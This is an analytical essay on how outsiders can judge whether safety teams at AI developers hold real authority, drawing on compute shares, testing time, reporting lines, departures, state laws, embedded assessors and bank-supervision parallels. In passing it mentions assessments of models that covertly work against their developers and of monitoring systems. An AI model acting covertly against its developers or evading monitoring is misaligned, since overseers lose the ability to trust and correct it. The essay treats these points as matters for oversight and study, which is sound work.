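OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that the team never received close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Instead, the team had a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz added that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly turned down the team's requests for chips repeatedly,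 and that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. OpenAI then dissolved the team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

OpenAI's promise was too vague to check. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing during the team's ten months without breaking the promise.

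The promised computing power also became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 million GPU-hours by July 2023, used 50 million in the first year, and doubled its use every year after that. It would use 750 million over the four years, and the 20 million promised to the team would be 2.7% of the total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2% of computing power. If that is a share of everything OpenAI was using, the shortfall was smaller than a comparison with 20% suggests. The agreement among Fortune's sources is better evidence that the shortfall was large, although they were anonymous and may have shared the team's grievances.

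Refused requests for computing power are more direct evidence of a safety team's weak authority than a small share of the total. A team may use 2% of the computing power because its experiments are small, but if management refuses its requests while granting similar ones from product teams, management has ranked its work lower. A developer could record the percentage of requests it grants to each group, but this would overstate the safety team's access if researchers had stopped making requests they expected to be refused.

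The best current figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. A single large training run could change the share in a sample as short as one week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The company calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

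Readers could confuse OpenAI's old promise with the overhead of its new monitoring, which Constantin (2026) also puts at about 20% in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The overhead is a share of the computing being monitored, so if monitoring covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add only 2% to the total. The safety team also may not control the computing used for monitoring, since the software runs whether or not anyone on the team has a question to investigate.

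A developer can also raise safety's share of its computing power by relabelling other work. Filters that screen customers' requests use a lot of computing power, so counting them as safety work would sharply raise the share without giving safety researchers anything. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, user and model. An auditor could use such a log to separate the filters from the experiments that safety staff chose to run.

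The source of a safety team's extra computing power also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take this computing power from its customers or from research into more capable models. If the developer takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but in one version of the model the extra safety work still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Obtaining computing power that the developer's capability researchers wanted would be stronger evidence of the safety team's authority.

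Missed deadlines need a similar check, because a safety team can miss one when its resources move to other safety work. In May 2026, Anthropic recorded in a public log that it had moved the deadline for the first phase of some "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September. It had shifted the resources to another safety goal that it expected to do more good.

### Staff numbers

The share of research staff working on safety indicates how much the safety function can investigate. It is weak evidence of authority, because hiring people does not oblige management to listen to them. The share can also mislead if much of the team does product work, such as building filters or making a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. That work makes products safer, but it mostly helps launches go ahead and seldom produces a reason to stop one.

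A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, sensibly asked for the number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. It asked companies to count each person once and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, so there is no current figure for the leading American developers. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported at least ten people, all on a team that it described as working on product safety.

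Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure as AI systems do more of the research. Ten people directing hundreds of AI agents may do more research than 50 people could two years ago, if they have the computing power to run the agents.

### Testing time and access to the final model

Testing time is the number of days between a developer finalizing the version it will release and launching it. If it is very short, the safety function may find a problem too late for anyone to act on it. Outsiders should also record the total time spent testing earlier versions, because a three-day final test may only confirm the results of three months of earlier testing.

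In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, another summary of the report, OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of the final model. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its evaluations faster and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released.

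Automation is a plausible explanation, since software can do overnight what once took people weeks. But it works best for dangers people already know how to measure, and the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update was not one of them.

SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra provide the best current figure for OpenAI. Because OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio's preliminary findings, the final version was probably no more than 18 days old at launch. The company's own staff may have tested earlier versions for much longer.

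One measure of access to the final model is the percentage of safety tests that staff ran, or repeated, on the exact version that customers received. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the version it tested. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, but the summary in the model's documentation did not mention them. Such changes may well be harmless, but if the product team can make them without asking the safety function, the safety function has approved a different model from the one on sale.

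A public launch date may also be the wrong end point for measuring testing time. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely, so testing time for those risks ends on the day staff get access.

The length of testing is better evidence of the safety function's authority when outsiders know who chose it. If management sets a launch date and testers must finish before it, the product schedule determines how much the company learns. Short tests are still compatible with strong authority if management postpones the launch whenever the safety function asks for more time.

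### The safety head's rank, pay and bonus

An evaluator can measure rank by counting the managers between the head of safety and the chief executive, and noting whether any of them is also responsible for producing new models. OpenAI changed its safety teams' reporting line in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. There was therefore at least one manager between Jain and the chief executive, and probably two if Glaese reported to Chen.

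The merger may have helped the safety teams learn about new models earlier. Glaese had also led OpenAI's alignment work, so the teams came under someone familiar with safety. But the same vice president is now responsible for both research and safety, so a conflict between them may end with that vice president and never reach the chief executive. An outsider could check for this by asking how often Jain meets the chief executive or the board without Glaese or Chen.

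Pay is harder to interpret, for the reasons that make CRO centrality a poor fit for AI developers. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Such figures are rarely public, and judging whether this one is high requires knowing what OpenAI pays product leaders of the same rank. Public share sales may help, because they require companies to disclose what they pay their top executives. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, but a head of safety who is not among its top executives will be left out of these disclosures, as many banks' risk officers were.

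Bonuses may matter more than the level of pay, as the opposing incentives in Berg's mortgage study suggest. The relevant measure is how much pay safety staff would lose if a launch slipped by three months. The leading developers do not appear to publish their bonus terms, so no current figure is available.

Safety staff who get no launch bonus may still own shares. If an employee holds $2 million of them and a successful launch raises their value by 5%, the employee gains $100,000. A disaster would lower the shares' value, but it might happen years later, after the employee has sold them. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by giving safety staff more of their pay in cash, or by making them wait longer before they can sell their shares.

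### How to read departures

AI researchers change jobs often, so turnover on a safety team is informative only when compared with turnover elsewhere in the company. Suppose that 6 of 30 safety researchers (20%) leave in a year, while 15% of the other researchers do. Even if safety researchers were no more likely to leave than the other researchers, six or more of them would leave in about 29% of years by chance.

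Losing half of a safety team would be hard to attribute to chance. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had left. This was one former employee's estimate, and it came without a comparable figure for other researchers, who were also leaving.

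People's own reasons for leaving deserve more weight than other people's guesses. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune's list of departures also includes the co-founder John Schulman, who wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. Both went to Anthropic, and anyone who read only the list of names would probably count both departures as protests. A record of departures should therefore list the person's stated reason, the company's account and outside inferences separately, and leave the stated reason blank for people who gave none. Stated reasons are not fully reliable, since people may want to stay on good terms with a former employer whose shares they own.

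The record should also include whether the company refills the post, how quickly and at what rank. OpenAI did not replace Sutskever and Leike as heads of a separate Superalignment team, because the team no longer existed. But when Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety systems became public in July 2026, the company immediately named Jain as interim head. By 18 August, a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim". OpenAI filled this post quickly, but within a structure run by a research executive.

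Outsiders may not hear about such changes. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months.

A reorganisation can change a team's authority even if nobody leaves. In the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, both sides describe much the same arrangement. According to Constantin, the *Financial Times* wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI confirmed that separate leaders for these areas reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so headcount would not show the change. The effect on authority depends on whether anyone below Jain still assesses a model's risks as a whole, and whether that person can object to a launch when each specialist has only a moderate concern.

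Dismissals should be measured separately from other departures because management chooses them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had co-led the programme for safety cases and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They deny being the source of a leak to the news site *The Information*, and argue that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal.

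CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI stood by its decision to fire three researchers when they warned that other safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. The dismissals are weak evidence about the safety function's authority if the three broke a clear rule that OpenAI applies to everyone, but strong evidence if product staff share similar information with outsiders and keep their jobs. In either case, a fall in the number of objections in the launch log after October would support the researchers' warning, unless the models had also become safer.

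### Four developers in late 2026

| Developer | Computing for safety | Version tested | Senior safety post |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No share published | Outside testers received early and final versions of GPT-5.5 | Head of safety, under a vice president of research and safety |
| Anthropic | About 6% of research and development computing in one week | The version it released | Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that a co-founder took over in 2024 |
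| Google DeepMind | No share published | Minor changes after testing | The Future of Life Institute calls for an executive risk officer |
| xAI | No share published | Did not answer the survey | None identified |

Since the reports of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI has committed more computing power to monitoring but placed its safety teams under research management. Anthropic has begun to publish a computing share, although a single figure cannot show whether it is rising or falling. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover misalignment and internal use. It would need to publish staff or computing figures to show that the people responsible have the resources for this extra work.

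The evidence on xAI is the most negative. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team there, and CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its already small team had announced they were leaving. The Institute relied on public material because xAI did not return its survey, so it could have missed staff whom the company never mentions. Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before Heidecke left OpenAI and the teams there merged, which shows how quickly such information goes out of date.

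### When headcount doubles but influence may fall

An invented developer reports these figures for two consecutive years:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 40 | 80 |
| Safety staff who review launches | 30 | 35 |
| All research staff | 400 | 1,000 |
| Safety staff as a share of research staff | 10% | 8% |
| Safety computing, million GPU-hours | 8 | 12 |
| All research and development computing, million GPU-hours | 100 | 400 |
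| Safety share of computing | 8% | 3% |
| Typical days from final version to launch | 20 | 6 |

The developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety team and increased the team's computing power by half. But 35 of the 40 new members do product work, and only five review launches. Computing power per team member has fallen from 200,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. If every reviewer works on a launch from the day the final version is ready, the time available for review has dropped from 600 working days (30 reviewers × 20 days) to 210 (35 reviewers × 6 days).

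In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the team reaches its own view before five launches in ten instead of nine, the share of launches it settles falls from 72% to 40% (0.8 × 0.5). This again assumes that the chief executive independently investigates one launch in five.

Shorter testing time before a launch may have an innocent explanation. The team could have automated its tests, started work on earlier versions, or found more efficient ways to run its experiments. Records of how many planned tests the team finished before each launch, and how much time it requested, would help distinguish these cases from a loss of authority. A team that asked for 15 days and got six was overruled on the schedule, but one that chose six days after automating its tests may have kept its authority.

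## Verifying the indicators from outside

Someone outside the developer has to check its own figures for staff, computing power and testing time, and some of these checks cost much more than others.

### Matching each indicator to a check

A check is reliable if a developer with a powerless safety function could not easily pass it. Roughly from least to most expensive, outsiders can read public documents, rely on statements that carry a legal penalty if false, question staff in confidence, inspect minutes and decision files, or keep someone inside the company all year.

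| Indicator | Cheapest reliable check | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Written right to stop a launch | Published framework or committee charter | Anyone |
| Expertise on the board's safety committee | Directors' published careers | Anyone |
| Safety head's rank and reporting line | Share prospectus or regulatory filing | Investors, regulators |
| Committee meetings held before launches | Minutes, compared with release dates | Directors |
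| Safety head's bonus and protection from dismissal | Employment contract | The board, executives and the safety head |
| Computing power delivered to safety staff | Logs of computing jobs | Staff, and assessors with system access |
| Testing time on the final version | Outside testers' dated reports | Testers, and the public if they publish |
| Objections that staff never raised | Confidential survey | Only the staff concerned |
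| Overrides | Decision files, checked in private interviews | Executives and safety staff |
| Results moved below a review threshold | Continuous access to test logs | Staff, and assessors with system access |

Most of what the public can see is formal authority and standing. Only people who work for the developer can see overrides and unspoken objections, which bear most directly on real authority.

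A regulated statement deserves more trust than a press release and is just as easy for outsiders to read. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in a share prospectus such as Anthropic's, so the company's lawyers have reason to check any sentence about who oversees safety, but also to leave such sentences out.

Sometimes the simplest way to check a claim is to ask another person. According to *The Wall Street Journal*'s 2025 account of OpenAI, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a safety board review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. An outsider with the right to ask two people the same question could have found the same discrepancy.

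### What the laws obtain

| Law | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get | Does it reach decision authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Only as the developer describes it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports | Only as the developer describes it |
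| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Safety framework, audit findings | All materials the auditor needs | Where the developer's own rules cover it |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign | Summaries, where needed | Full framework, report on each model | Yes, though in the developer's words |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures they follow these processes. A developer can meet both requirements by describing a process in which the chief executive decides alone. The developer need not name the decision-maker, record disagreements or give its safety function a vote.

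The Act makes a published veto more credible because it forbids materially false statements about whether the developer follows its framework. Suppose a framework promises that no model will be released without the head of safety's written approval, and the chief executive releases one anyway. If the company then claims it followed the framework, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. A clearly worded veto is therefore better evidence than it was before 2026. But vague wording has become weaker evidence of bad intent, because a cautious lawyer would now recommend it to any client.

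Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Overriding a safety function's objection does not count as such an incident, however serious the objection. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision. They also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The state receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead.

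New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Even if it had stayed, the ban would have tested the outcome of a launch decision and not who made it. An office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, will oversee the developers. Its staff may know how to examine a risk officer's standing, but they will routinely receive only frameworks and incident reports.

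The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor gets access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the audit covers internal controls and governance, and that the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

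An Illinois auditor could inspect launch files, but would compare them with the developer's own framework. If the framework lets the chief executive launch against the safety function's advice, and she does so four times in a year, the developer has still complied. The audit would detect an override only where the framework forbids one or requires a record of it. A developer that wanted to show that its safety function has real authority could ask the auditor to count overrides anyway, which would take little extra work because the auditor would already have the files.

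The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing who decides. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must assign oversight of severe risks to a board committee or an independent body. They must also make at least one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive may not also run research or product development. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could not fill this role, judging by the title.

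For each model, a signatory to the EU's AI code of practice must explain to the AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. The company writes this account itself, but the European Commission can demand documents and has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. The code mentions anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. It does not require that anyone in a safety role hold a veto, and the public sees at most a summary of what the AI Office receives.

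### Whistleblowers and court records

Employees can report what the published documents omit, but the law protects only some of them. California's protections cover staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. An employee who is overruled on a launch may meet neither condition. For example, an OpenAI tester who objected to the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have been protected under such a rule.

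Employees who qualify for whistleblower protection can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report monthly, and send officers and directors a summary every quarter. California has a similar requirement. New York's act contains no whistleblower provisions. In the European Union, whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

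Inspectors can use the quarterly summaries to check a director's claim never to have heard of a dispute, because the director should have received a summary describing it. The number of reports is harder to interpret. No reports in a year could mean that staff settle their disagreements openly, or that they are afraid to report them. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but finds that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

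Lawsuits can produce sworn testimony and documents that no disclosure law requires. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California's suit against OpenAI alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the state could ask whether safety staff had warned that the test environment was insecure, who received the warning, and who let the evaluation go ahead. A settlement or a court order sealing the documents could keep the answers from the public. Because the attack happened during an internal evaluation, the case would be better evidence about authority over testing than over launches.

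Testimony also needs corroboration. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a 52-page memo he had sent to the company's independent directors two years earlier, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He had taken much of the material from Murati and had not checked it with others involved. Court records that include documents from the time, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, are strong evidence that a particular event occurred. But they cannot show how often management overrides its safety staff, because people sue over harm and their lawyers pick the most damaging files.

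### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator to whom an AI developer gives continuing access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. By that reasoning, an assessor should study how the company makes decisions, but the agreements of autumn 2026 mainly concern models.

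Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require some redactions.

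METR's work there has already exposed a gap between Anthropic's private and public statements that no outsider could have found from public documents. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it called a factor above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

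However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

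In September, Amodei proposed embedded assessors to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, a task broad enough to cover launch decisions. But the 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* cover models, monitoring systems, incidents and risk reports, and none has a title about who decided on a launch.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

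| Assessor | What it examines | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Two planned assessments |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December |
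| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these assessments is about launch decisions. The closest thing to a decision file is the safety case documentation that Transluce may read. Under OpenAI's draft guidelines, the head of safety can veto a training run after reviewing its safety case, so Transluce might come across a veto. But Transluce's task is to judge the evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

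The assessors would also find it hard to collect evidence from staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

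*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which add another obstacle. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a safety researcher told Apollo that management had ignored an objection, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document to publish this. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so repeated refusals on one subject would themselves be informative.

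These terms are still better than those in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. Under the new agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch.

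The assessors are funded differently. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from their employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz likens the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

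### Resident bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison holds for access but not for power. Teams of US bank examiners work with the largest banks all year. Examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, can question its officers under oath, and belong to agencies that can order changes. An AI assessor can do only what its agreement allows. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. However, METR can publish its findings, while examiners must keep most of theirs secret.

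Even examiners with legal powers may fail to act in time, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that examiners had criticised the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit in May 2022. They lowered the bank's rating in August and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which the bank would commit to fixing its problems. They had not finished the draft when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The review concluded that supervisors had underestimated the problems as the bank grew and had not made sure that it fixed the ones they found.

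The bank's managers also responded to a warning about interest rates by changing the assumptions in their model, which made the risk look smaller. An examiner who saw only the final figure would have missed this, just as a safety committee that saw only a passing test result would not know that engineers had repeated the test until the AI model passed.

Supervision can be useful even if it has failed in one case. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size in other districts. The closely watched banks had less risky loans and less volatile earnings, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Their examiners could back up criticism with orders, however, so the result may not carry over to assessors who can only publish their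 findings. A useful record for an AI developer would include the date of each finding, who received it, the deadline for a response and what the company did. Without these details, outsiders could not tell whether the company had acted on the findings.

### What outside ratings measure

Ratings are much cheaper than inspections, and they let readers compare several companies at a glance. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each area, and the published grades are averages of the experts' grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C.

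The index has no separate grade for decision authority, which falls mostly under risk governance, one of four indicators for safety frameworks. If all areas had equal weight, and all indicators within each area did too, risk governance would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall grade. Raising it from an F to an A would then add 0.17 points, less than half the gap between OpenAI (2.28) and Anthropic (2.66). The experts chose their own weights, so its actual share is unknown. In another area, governance and accountability, three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing rather than decision authority.

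The written remarks are more useful than the grades. The Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. Both remarks concern formal authority. The experts used public material and the companies' answers to a survey, and did not inspect launch files. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 were about whistleblowing policies.

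Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, including criteria for risk governance. Adding criteria makes such a rating a more precise measure of what a framework contains, but not of whether anyone follows it. A company could improve its score by publishing a better organisation chart. Ratings are therefore best used to find clauses worth checking and to see whether a developer changes them after criticism.

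### A minimum inspection

To find out whether a safety function has real authority, an inspector would need a sample of launch files, private interviews, and a register of overrides to compare with release dates. This requires far less access than assessing the models themselves.

The inspector should compile the list of launches from public announcements and the developer's deployment records, not from the safety function's list, which would omit any launch that never entered review. They should then read every file for a major new model and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a developer made 60 smaller releases in a year and management overrode the safety function on six of them. An inspector who reads 20 files at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six. If there was only one override, the chance falls to 33%. A random sample can therefore detect repeated overrides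 but can easily miss a single one, which is why the inspector should check every major launch. If the 20 files contain no overrides, the inspector can be about 95% confident that there were fewer than seven among the 60.

Each file should show what the safety function recommended, when, and who made the decision. The inspector then compares those dates with the release date. If reviewers asked for two more weeks on 3 March and the model came out on 7 March, the register should contain an override. If it does not, either the reviewers changed their minds, which the file should show, or somebody failed to record the override. An approval dated after the release is also a warning sign, because it suggests the signature was a formality.

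Interviews help the inspector check whether the files are accurate. The inspector should choose whom to interview and include product managers and former employees, since the safety team may exaggerate how often it was overruled and management may exaggerate how patiently it listened. Questions about particular launches work better than general ones, such as whether management respects safety, which most employees will answer politely. The inspector can ask employees what they recommended for a certain model in June, to whom, and how they learned of the decision. Their answers will include details that a colleague can confirm or contradict.

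Comparing the register with the interviews gives a rough estimate of how many overrides both missed. Suppose the register lists six overrides and the interviews uncover eight, with four appearing in both. The register then contains half of the overrides the interviews uncovered. If it also contains half of all overrides, there were 12 in total (6 × 8 ÷ 4), and two remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number is probably higher, because both sources are likely to include the notorious disputes and miss the quiet ones.

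Reading 25 files at a day each and holding 20 interviews at half a day each would take a modest 35 working days. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people more than eleven weeks, about four times as much work.

### Confidentiality, candour and capture

Developers can reasonably object that launch files contain trade secrets and descriptions of dangerous abilities. Outsiders also create security risks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by code names, but in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. An inspector can reduce the danger by reading files on the company's premises and taking away only dates, recommendations and decisions. The inspector could then publish only the number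 of launches, objections and overrides. These counts would not help a competitor build a better model, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would not apply to them. If a developer has only two or three launches a year, even the counts might identify the product, so the inspector could delay publication for a year.

Candour is harder to protect. If safety staff expect outsiders to read their advice, they may soften it or give it by phone. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members then came better prepared but also conformed more. Overall, the better preparation seemed to outweigh the conformity. A confidential inspector should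 cause less conformity than publication does, although a safety researcher who can lose their job has more to fear than a central banker.

A survey can protect individuals even from the inspector. Each employee privately rolls a die before answering whether they dropped an objection in the past year because they expected to lose. On a one they answer yes, on a six they answer no, and otherwise they tell the truth. Nobody can then tell whether a particular yes is true. If a fraction *p* of staff did drop an objection, the expected share of yes answers is

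1/6 + (2/3) × *p*

If 15 of 30 employees answer yes, the estimate for *p* is 50%. The margin of error is about 27 percentage points, so the method would reveal a widespread problem but not a small change from one year to the next.

Assessors may also come to depend on the company they assess, or to like the people there. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In banking, a 2009 study that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, described examiners who had grown too deferential to the banks they supervised. Ratings can also depend on who does the examining. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied US banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting, and found that the federal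 examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often.

The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. Others received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors sometimes repeated the auditor's measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but AI developers there still hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

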